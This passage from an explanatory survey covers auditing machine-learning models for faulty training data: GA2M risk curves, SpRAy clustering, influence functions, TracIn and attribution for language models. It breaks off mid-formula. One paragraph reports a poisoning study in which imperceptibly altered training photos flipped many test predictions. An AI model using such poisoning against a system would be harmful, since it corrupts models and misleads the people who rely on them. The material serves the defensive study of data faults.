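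*LIME-LLM* (2026) tries to solve the second problem by having a language model write fluent replacements instead of leaving gaps. It reports AUC improvements of 34% to 135% over standard LIME. If these are relative gains, LIME must have scored below 0.43 on the task with the largest gain, because AUC cannot exceed 1. That is worse than guessing, so either LIME systematically ranked the wrong words first or something in the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Fluent replacements also make the explanation depend on a second model's choice of words, and *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that synthetic text can contain artefacts that affect the tested model's output.

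## Reading a whole model to find faulty assumptions in its data

Even when SP-LIME chooses which decisions to explain, an operator reads only a few explanations and can miss a fault that shows up in other decisions. Looking at everything a model learned from a dataset is a more thorough way to audit it. For data in tables, the operator can train a model that a person can read in full. For images, where a single pixel means little, a program can explain every decision and sort the explanations into groups.

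### A model made of curves

A GA2M is a generalized additive model (GAM) that has terms for pairs of features as well as a curve for each single feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability *p* that a patient dies. The function g converts it to a scale on which the terms can be added, which for probabilities is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). β₀ is a constant, f_j is the curve for feature j, and f_ij is the surface for features i and j together. Each curve and surface averages zero over the training data, so an operator can delete one without shifting the overall level of the predictions.

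Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a GA2M to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Their algorithm first fits a curve for each feature, then ranks every pair of features by how well the pair explains the remaining errors, and adds the best pairs. The final model included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 features.

Each graph shows the feature's value on the horizontal axis and the points it adds to the risk score on the vertical axis. The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A score of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk, so an 86-year-old who is otherwise average has a score of −1.85 and a risk of about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises that patient's risk to about 30% or more. Error bars show how much the curve varied when the team retrained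 the model on 100 random resamples of the patients.

Plotting a pair of features requires a heat map. The heat map for age and cancer shows the highest risk for the youngest cancer patients, probably because their cancers began in childhood.

### The rule that asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, a large US project trained several kinds of model to predict deaths from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature.

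Another of the models was a list of readable rules, and the asthma example came from it. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true in the data because asthmatic patients usually received intensive care. But if a hospital had treated them as outpatients because of their low predicted risk, it would have withdrawn the care that made the risk low.

The team concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as deleting the asthma column or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have known. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern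 too, but they could see the weight and change it.

The rule list was not the most accurate model and nobody deployed it, but it was useful because it exposed a fault in the data that every model trained on that data was likely to learn. Caruana and colleagues don't report testing whether the networks had learned the pattern, but it would be surprising if the networks hadn't.

### The same patients twenty years later

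Caruana and colleagues trained their GA2M on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. They trained another GA2M on the records of almost 300,000 patients to predict which of them would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives each model's AUC on held-out patients.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
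| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small models into one that is hard to read, and neither clearly beat the GA2M. The table leaves out neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia dataset in the 1990s. The GA2M beat logistic regression by 0.014, which is most of that margin.

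The asthma pattern appeared again. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also looked wrong, because both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also get earlier care and more of it, but wanted to investigate before changing the model. In the later talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana adds a history of heart disease to the list.

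In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) returned to the pneumonia data and measured these effects. The odds of dying were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. For a patient with a 10% risk of dying, 20% lower odds mean a risk of about 8%. Different types of model gave nearly the same estimates, which is good evidence that the patterns come from the data.

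The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which is odd for such an important measurement. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. For 91% of patients the column contained a 0, which meant that nobody had measured the rate or that someone had assumed it was normal. A hospital that recorded every patient's actual heart rate would therefore give the model values that were absent from its training data.

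Whether a pattern is a fault can depend on what the model is for. Caruana argues that the pneumonia model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

He also advises operators to leave suspicious columns in the data during an audit and to delete or edit their terms afterwards. This seems right, because if someone removes the asthma column before training, other columns may still carry part of the same pattern, as they did for the patient IDs in the mammography data. The auditor would then have no asthma curve in which to see it.

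### Jumps at round numbers

A jump in a risk curve at a round number is a sign that people treated patients differently on either side of it. For example, a doctor may make a different decision once a blood value passes 4.0, even though the patient's body does not change abruptly at that point. Caruana says such jumps are "almost always due to human/social/policy effects".

Suppose untreated patients have a 19% risk of dying when a blood value is 3.9 and a 21% risk when it is 4.1 (these numbers are invented). Doctors start a treatment at 4.0 that halves the risk. The records will show a risk of 19% at 3.9 and 10.5% at 4.1, and a model trained on them will predict a lower risk for the sicker patient. This drop in risk may also mean that doctors start the treatment too late, since patients just below 4.0 might have benefited from it. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the drop spreads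 over a range of values and the risk curve has a hump.

Lengerich and colleagues search for both shapes automatically. To test for a jump, they replace a step in the curve with a straight line between the neighbouring points and calculate how much worse the new curve fits the recorded outcomes:

T = log P(outcomes | curve with the step) − log P(outcomes | curve with the line)

A large T means the step is probably real. Humps are identified by finding where the curve changes from rising to falling. Valleys are ignored because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle, with higher risk on both sides.

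In the pneumonia data, the risk of death jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. High blood creatinine is a sign of failing kidneys, yet patients above 5 mg/dL died less often than the rest of the curve would suggest. Lengerich and colleagues then examined intensive care records that one hospital had collected over several decades. The risk rose with blood sodium above 145 mEq/L, as expected, but started to fall at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145.

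The most recent of these records also list treatments. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes once sodium reached 150, and they used continuous dialysis much more often once creatinine reached 3 and again at 6. This makes the explanation far more credible, because the treatment records are evidence from outside the model. They don't prove that the treatments caused the drops, which Lengerich and colleagues say would take studies that follow new patients.

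Some jumps have no clear explanation. The age curve from 2015 rises suddenly at 67 and at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the rise at 67 could reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The rise at 86 could come from doctors treating very old patients differently, but the error bars there are wide and it could also be an accident of the sample.

Thresholds in medical practice also change. In the oldest intensive care records, the risk jumped at ages 50, 55, 60 and 80. In later versions, the first three jumps had smoothed out, but the one at 80 remained. A model trained on the old records would contain assumptions about care that no longer held.

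### Sorting explanations into groups

A curve for each pixel of a photo would be useless, because the same pixel shows a horse in one photo and sky in the next. Reading explanations one at a time is also risky. An explanation can look valid simply because that image doesn't contain the misleading feature, as the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, explains every decision and groups the explanations by similarity.

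SpRAy first makes a relevance map for each image, using a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the model's score for a class, such as "horse", and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron j divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 0.4 and 0.2. At the end, every pixel has a relevance, and these add up to the original score. Unlike LIME, this method requires access to the model's internals, but it doesn't need thousands of altered copies of the image.

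SpRAy then shrinks the maps to the same small size, 20 by 20 squares in these experiments, and links each map to the *k* maps most similar to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues set *k* to the logarithm of the number of images. The links form a table W, in which W_ij is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 if not. A second table, D, has the number of links of each map on its diagonal. Spectral clustering looks for groups in the difference:

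L = D − W

The eigenvalues of L indicate how many groups there are. (An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Lv = λv.) If the maps fall into three groups with no links between them, exactly three eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have some links, so the operator looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden increase, called the eigengap.

If four maps form two separate pairs, with a link only within each pair, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros indicate two groups. If a weak link with a strength of 0.1 then connects the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large gap still comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups.

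A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group, and a person looks at the maps and photos in each group to work out what they have in common. The eigenvalues also help to decide which classes to examine first. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared them across 20 object classes and looked more closely at those with the clearest signs of separate groups.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

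Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photos. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patterns from different areas of an image. The network was much better across all 20 classes, with a mean average precision of 72% against 60%. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks photos that contain the object above those that don't. The two were almost equal on horses, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

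For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse photos. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another, it was on hurdles and other objects from riding competitions. In the other two, it was on a source tag, a small copyright notice near the bottom left corner. Those two groups differed only in whether the photo was in portrait or landscape format. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag because they came from the same online collection, and researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing the tags.

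Clustering the photos themselves or the neural network's maps did not reveal these groups. The groups therefore came from what the Fisher vector classifier relied on, not simply from how the photos looked.

To confirm this, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photo. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. They then added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Beyond these individual examples, the team compared test photos with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses when the tag was present, while the network did about equally well on both sets. Together, these tests are convincing evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag.

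Finding the tag is a weaker test of SpRAy itself, because the researchers had already discovered it by looking at individual relevance maps. The aeroplane result is better evidence, because people had looked through the neural network's maps for all 20 classes and found nothing wrong with the aeroplane class. SpRAy separated out a group of aeroplane photos in which the relevance was along the top and bottom edges.

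The cause was how the data had been prepared. The network needed square images, so the team had padded wide photos by repeating the pixels at the edge, which gave many aeroplane photos plain blue strips. They tried five other ways of making the photos square, including mirroring, cropping and random noise. All five lowered the average aeroplane score of aeroplane photos, and noise lowered it most. Sky-blue strips also raised the aeroplane score of photos that contained no aeroplane.

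### Recent audits of medical images

The way brain scans are prepared can also affect what a model learns from them. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) examined a common step in which software removes everything except the brain from a scan. They used 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people, and kept each person's scans in the same part of the data. They also made black-and-white versions, which keep shapes but lose the fine differences between grey and white matter. They trained the same kind of network up to 30 times on each version.

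| Scans | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.1% |
| Whole head, black and white | 78.0% |
| Brain only | 81.6% |
| Brain only, black and white | 81.6% |

The black-and-white figures are for the highest of three brightness thresholds. Removing the grey tones made no difference to accuracy on the brain-only scans, so the networks probably made little use of them. The relevance maps also suggested this. Maps from networks trained on brain-only scans highlighted the outline of the brain, and correlated more strongly with maps from the black-and-white versions (0.51 to 0.58) than with the whole-head maps (at most 0.23). Tinauer and colleagues also clustered the maps, as in SpRAy, to study the networks' errors.

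They conclude that removing the skull creates an artificial outline, which the networks use as a shortcut. The evidence for this is good, but it is less clear that using the outline is a mistake. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's shape contains real information about the disease. The black-and-white scans of the whole head, with the skull left in, also gave most of the improvement. Testing the networks on scans stripped by a different program would help show whether they rely on signs of the disease or on artifacts of the software.

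For chest X-rays, an operator can use anatomy for part of the inspection. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups images from the CheXpert collection by where a model finds evidence for the task and for a shortcut, then lays an outline of the lungs over each group's average map. In all the groups, the shortcut regions were outside the lungs, and the task regions mostly overlapped the lungs. An operator could use this comparison to flag suspicious groups without knowing the shortcut in advance. It would not help with a misleading object inside the lungs, such as a drain that doctors inserted after the diagnosis.

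An operator can also look for shortcuts before training a model. G-AUDIT, the method in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), checks attributes such as age, hospital and scanner type, and flags those that are both useful for predicting the label and easy to detect in the data. Many of the most detectable candidates were missing values, much like the zeros in the heart rate column. G-AUDIT is quicker than studying relevance maps, but it can only check attributes that someone has recorded, and the PASCAL photos had no column for source tags.

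### Faults that these audits miss

When two columns contain the same information, a GA2M can split an effect between them. Suppose a dataset had one column for asthma and another for inhaler prescriptions, and nearly every patient with a 1 in either column had a 1 in both. An effect of −0.22 on the risk score could become −0.11 in each curve, which is easier to overlook. An operator who noticed only the asthma curve and removed it would leave half the effect in place. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a column can change the curves of the others, and that the curves show correlations, not causes.

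A model's size can also make it hard to read in full. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could read in an afternoon, but the hospital readmission model has over 4,000. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients instead of going through them all. These are again local explanations, but they are exact because the model does add up those terms.

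Rare faults are hard to find with SpRAy because it links each map to a fixed number of others, *k*. With 1,000 images, *k* is about 7. If only three images have a misleading tag, each has at most two similar maps to link to, so at least five of its links go to ordinary maps and the three can't form a separate group. A smaller *k* would help, but it could break the ordinary maps into meaningless fragments. A GA2M shows rare cases on its curves, but with wide error bars. In the pneumonia model, risk drops above age 100, and Caruana and colleagues think this is probably an accident because the data contain very few patients that old.

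A fault that affects nearly every image forms the main group, so an operator who opens only the small, unusual groups would miss it. The Fisher vector classifier, for example, recognised boats in almost all boat photos by the water beneath them, and it counted parts of some boats as evidence against the label.

SpRAy also compares maps square by square, so it works best when a misleading feature is always in the same place. A tag that appeared in a different place in each photo would produce quite different maps. For brain scans, *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reduces this problem by warping the maps to a standard brain before clustering them. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes clustering the relevance of the network's internal features instead. This relevance can be summed over the whole image so that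 position no longer matters.

Someone still has to decide whether each pattern is a fault, because the curves and groups don't show which ones are. In the pneumonia model, the curve for cancer raises the predicted risk and the curve for asthma lowers it, and the model uses both in the same way. A doctor can see that the asthma curve is wrong, because both conditions should make pneumonia more dangerous. For an unfamiliar blood test, or for the brain outlines in the Alzheimer's scans, even an expert may need new data to decide whether a pattern is a fault.

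## Tracing bad decisions back to training examples

The asthma curve shows an operator that a model learned a false rule, but not which patients the model learned it from. Training data attribution can identify those patients by estimating how a decision would change without a given training example. The exact method is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the two decisions. Doing this for 50,000 examples would mean training 50,000 more models, so most methods estimate the effect without retraining.

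### Giving one example a little more weight

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an old technique from statistics for this purpose. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ)

The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. At the lowest point, all these rates are zero, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0.

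Now give one training example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The best parameters shift by a small amount Δ, and the slopes must be zero at the new lowest point:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, the first term is approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how fast each slope of R changes as each parameter changes. The second term is approximately ε ∇L(z, θ̂), because the error in it is a product of two small numbers. Solving for Δ gives

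Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. The loss on a test example, meaning any decision the operator wants to explain, changes by its own gradient times Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on that decision:

I(z, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Both gradients are taken at θ̂, and ᵀ turns the first into a row so that the product is a single number. A positive influence means more weight on z would make the model do worse on the test example. Deleting z removes its weight of 1/n, so ε is −1/n and the test loss changes by about −I/n. Papers differ in sign convention. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, a positive score means the model would be less confident in its prediction without the training example.

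### A worked example with one parameter

Suppose a model predicts the same hospital stay of θ days for every patient. Its loss is half the squared error, ½(θ − y)², where y is the actual stay. In this invented example, ten training patients have an average recorded stay of 5 days, so the fitted value is θ̂ = 5. One record is 14 days because of a typing error, and the other nine average 4 days. A new patient stays for 3 days, so the loss on her is ½(5 − 3)² = 2.

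The gradient of this loss is θ − y, which is 2 for the new patient and −9 for the wrong record. The second derivative is 1 for every patient, so H is 1. The influence of the wrong record is −2 × 1 × (−9) = 18, so deleting that record should change the new patient's loss by −18/10 = −1.8. Retraining without it gives θ = 4 and a loss of 0.5, so the true change is −1.5.

| Training record | Gradient | Influence on the new patient's loss | Estimated change if deleted | True change |
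|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (wrong) | −9 | 18 | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| 4 days | 1 | −2 | +0.2 | +0.23 |

The estimates have the right signs and order, but they are slightly off because the formula treats a curve as a straight line.

The Hessian matters more when a model has many parameters. It measures how strongly the other training examples constrain the parameters, which Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of those examples. A single example can cause a large shift in the parameters if that shift would increase the loss on few other examples.

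### Comparing the estimates with retraining

A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too many to compute and invert. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating H⁻¹∇L(test) once for each decision, using products of the Hessian and a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. They can then multiply the result by each training example's gradient.

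They checked the estimates for a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits by deleting and retraining without the 500 training images that most influenced its prediction on one misclassified digit. The estimated and true changes matched closely. This is a favourable case because the theory assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and neither is usually true of a neural network.

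For a neural network that had not finished training, the correlation between estimated and true changes was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and after deleting each image, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. The test therefore leaves out the differences that a new random start would cause, which can be much larger than the effect of one image.

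Koh and Liang's hospital example is closer to an audit. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients, each with 127 features, to predict who would return to the hospital within 30 days. Only 24 patients in the data were children, and 3 of them had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving 4 children, 3 of whom had. The model then misclassified many children in the test data. Its weights did not reveal the fault, because 14 other features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But for a misclassified child picked at random, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example.

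Attribution can't list the 20 children missing from the data, but four patients having that much influence strongly suggests that the data contain too few like them. The fault was also unusually easy to trace because the whole pattern came from four records.

### Following the training run instead

In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), Garima, Liu and colleagues object that developers rarely train deep networks long enough to reach the point of lowest loss, which influence functions assume. They also object to measuring an example's influence by deleting it. If a dataset contains two near copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing because the model learns the same thing from the other. An operator would then wrongly conclude that neither matters.

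Their method, TracIn, keeps the training data as it is and adds up how much the test loss fell each time training used the example. In the simplest form of training, each step uses one example z and moves the parameters by −η ∇L(z), where η is the step size. The step therefore lowers the test loss by about η ∇L(test) · ∇L(z), and the sum over all steps t that used z is

TracIn(z, test) = Σ η_t ∇L(test, θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t)

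This method needs gradients but no Hessian. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. In the idealised version, which uses the true fall in test loss at each training step, the scores of all training examples add up to the total fall in test loss.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the assumption of one example per step unrealistic, since real training uses batches to save time. Replaying every step would also take too much computation, so the practical version, TracInCP, uses only a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this can make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also matters. In a test on handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the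 full calculation better than the last one did, because the gradients become very small once the loss stops falling.

TracIn can give a different result from an influence function, as the hospital stays show. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The gradients there are −3 for the new patient and −14 for the wrong record, so the record's score is 0.1 × 42 = +4.2. The record helps at first because any long stay pulls the prediction up from 0 towards 3. Once θ reaches 5, its score is 0.1 × 2 × (−9) = −1.8. The two scores add up to +2.4, which makes the wrong record a proponent under TracIn, even though the final model would do better without it.

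TracIn describes what an example did during training, while an influence function estimates what would happen if someone deleted it. An operator deciding what to delete needs the influence function's estimate. Garima and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates. Leaving out the first checkpoint here would give the TracIn score the right sign.

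### Finding wrong labels

Both methods can help find mislabelled examples by measuring self-influence, which is the influence of an example on its own loss. If someone labels a photo of a cat "dog", the model learns the wrong answer only from that photo, while it learns the right answer from the other cat photos, so the mislabelled photo's self-influence is high. In the hospital example, the size of a record's self-influence is its squared gradient, which is 81 for the wrong record and 1 for a stay of 4 days. A person can then check the examples in order, starting with the highest self-influence.

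Koh and Liang tried this on a spam filter trained on 4,147 emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% and simulated a reviewer who corrected every flipped label they reached. Over 40 repetitions, checking the emails with the highest self-influence first found the flipped labels faster than starting with the highest loss or checking in random order.

Garima and colleagues made the errors more realistic. They first trained a network on the correct labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. For 10% of the photos, they then changed the label to the wrong class that this network rated most likely, to imitate the errors someone might make by confusing two similar classes. Training on the corrupted labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. They ranked the photos using TracIn, influence functions and a third attribution method, representer points. The table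 converts their percentages into numbers of photos, and the random row shows the result expected by chance.

| Order of checking | Wrong labels found in the first 10,000 photos (out of 5,000) |
|---|---|
| TracIn | More than 4,000 |
| Influence functions or representer points | Fewer than 2,500 |
| Random | About 1,000 |

A reviewer using TracIn would find that at least two in five of the labels they checked were wrong, compared with one in ten if they checked labels at random. Correcting the errors that TracIn found also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other two methods. All three methods used only the network's last layer, because the full Hessian took too much computation, so influence functions might do better on the whole network.

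Different checkpoints also exposed different errors. An early checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while a later one ranked more mislabelled trucks there, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

The method depends on wrong labels being exceptions. When errors follow a pattern, as in the clinic that records every bad cough as pneumonia, the wrong labels reinforce one another, so none has an unusually high self-influence. A correctly labelled but rare case can also rank near the top because nothing else in the data resembles it. A person has to check each label, because automatically deleting the top of the list would remove some of the most useful training examples.

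### Similar examples and responsible examples

Attribution methods often return training examples that look like the test example, but Koh and Liang show that a simple similarity search can give quite different results. In a logistic regression, a training example's influence depends on its similarity to the test example, on how badly the model does on it, and on how much the change it makes to the model would raise the loss on the other training examples. As a result, a training image of a 7 can make the model worse at recognising another 7.

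They also compared two classifiers that both correctly recognised a photo of a fish. For the older type, a support vector machine, a training photo's influence fell steadily the more its pixels differed from those of the fish photo, so a search for similar photos would have found much the same examples. For a neural network, some of the most helpful training photos were of dogs that looked nothing like the fish.

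For text, the evidence that gradient-based attribution beats simpler methods is mixed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a standard word-matching search formula, beats gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and loses on others. Simple measures of similarity have also matched influence functions on text classification. Word search may do well partly because some benchmarks reward finding a document that states a fact, which word search is designed to do, even if that document isn't the reason the model learned the fact.

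*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites the finding that TracIn overestimates the influence of some outliers because their gradients are so large. This helps an operator find wrong labels, but the same few outliers can appear in the explanations of many unrelated decisions. Garima and colleagues therefore removed misclassified training examples from their lists before reading them.

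A text classifier sorted Wikipedia articles into classes such as "office holder" and "artist". For an article about Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain, the three strongest remaining opponents were all articles about artists. Two of the artists were also politicians and the third was a politician's son, so an operator could see why the classifier might confuse the two classes.

A training example that causes a bad decision can also look normal. Koh and Liang used influence functions to alter single training photos of dogs and fish too slightly for anyone to notice. They retrained the top layer of a network on 1,800 photos, one of them altered. By tailoring the alteration to each test photo, they reversed the network's answer on 335 of the 591 test photos it had classified correctly. An operator who traced one of these errors to the altered photo would see an ordinary animal with the correct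 label, and would have to retrain without the photo to show convincingly that it caused the error.

### Attribution for large language models

A large language model has billions of parameters, so storing a full gradient for each training document would take more space than the documents themselves. One solution is to use gradients from only some of the model's layers. Another is to multiply each gradient by a random table of numbers, which makes it much shorter while roughly preserving the products that TracIn needs. Garima and colleagues used this method to shorten gradients to 1,472 numbers for a large image network. They also suggest storing the shortened gradients in a search index, so that one quick search finds the most influential examples.

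Long documents make attribution harder because only a few of their words may be relevant. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* finds that repeated information and irrelevant text make attribution worse. It proposes scoring each token (a word or part of a word) and combining only the highest scores in each document.

The strictest common test of such methods is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, and measure how well the totals predict the models' outputs. This is much closer to what an operator wants to know than whether the top documents look relevant, but it takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours, or a month on eight GPUs,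 to validate its attributions by retraining. Few operators could run such a check on a large commercial model.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the training data. The high correlations for Koh and Liang's small models may therefore not hold for large ones.

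One likely reason is that many documents contribute to the same behaviour. If a model learns a false claim from 1,000 web pages, deleting one of them will barely change the model. The effect of a single deletion can also be smaller than the random variation between two training runs. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of deleting a whole group, because their formula assumes that the model changes only a little.

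Attributing a decision to groups of training examples is a partial answer. TracIn scores each copy of an example separately, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* notes that these scores can be added up over a whole dataset. An operator could then compare websites or batches of purchased data instead of single documents. This would help find many real faults, because a processing mistake usually affects a whole batch. But if the individual scores are all wrong in the same direction, adding them up doesn't remove the error.

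Attribution can also arguably be held to a lower standard of accuracy. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by how useful it is for decisions about training data, and that explanation is its distinctive use. Judging it by usefulness seems reasonable for an audit, because if a rough ranking leads someone to a batch of corrupted documents, they can read them and confirm the fault. But a rough ranking is a poor basis for deleting data that nobody has checked.

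### Screening data before training

Some faults can be caught earlier. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and elsewhere, describes a way to flag training data that is likely to give a language model an unwanted trait, such as flattering its users. The researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is a direction inside the model that represents the trait.

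They then measure how far each response in the training data points in this direction, compared with the model's own response to the same prompt. A large difference suggests that training on the example would strengthen the trait. The operator can make this comparison before training, and drop or rewrite the example if needed. As with TCAV, however, someone must first think of the trait to test for.

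### Faults that Anthropic traced in Claude

Wrong labels cause trouble in the largest models too. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its February 2026 report on the model, Anthropic describes a behaviour it calls "answer thrashing". During training, the model repeatedly reached the correct answer to a geometry problem, 24, in its written calculations. But it kept answering 48, and its comments about doing so became increasingly agitated.

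The answer key used in training was wrong, so the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic often saw the same behaviour on other problems with incorrect answer keys. It also traced the output of 48 to an internal feature that was active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. This supports the explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The case is convincing because anyone can check that the label is wrong, although the card does not give the share of wrong labels that led to thrashing.

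The card also reports that Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a company invented for a 2024 safety experiment. Anthropic believes this happened because the model had trained on many transcripts released with the experiment's paper. The transcripts did not mention the paper, so nothing in them marked the company as fictional. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally made the same mistake but did not follow the invented instructions.

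Early versions of Opus 4.6 had another fault. They sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The system card describes the behaviour without naming a cause, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) later reported one. In the paper's tool, one language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate.

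One English message mentioned drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the writer's first language from small signs and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found matching examples.

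This is a good way to trace a fault, even though it did not start from influence scores. The descriptions often contain false details, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but they suggested a specific fault to look for in the data. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter summary, describes the training data as the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the data corroborated their hypothesis, which is safer. Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would show whether they were the whole cause.

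## Whether people find flaws they were not told about

An explanation helps an audit only if someone who reads it notices the flaw. Researchers often demonstrate a method on a flaw they already know about, which makes noticing it look easier than it is. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests the harder case, where the reader doesn't know about the flaw beforehand. In its example, an engineer has to check a network that detects knee arthritis from X-rays, and she doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images.

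### Planting a flaw and confirming it

The team used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photos of ten dog breeds. They added a signal to the training images of one class: a small tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

A network trained on such images might still ignore the signal, so the team measured its reliance with a spurious score. For a signal that marks class c, the score is

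S = P(answer is c with the signal added | answer was another class without it)

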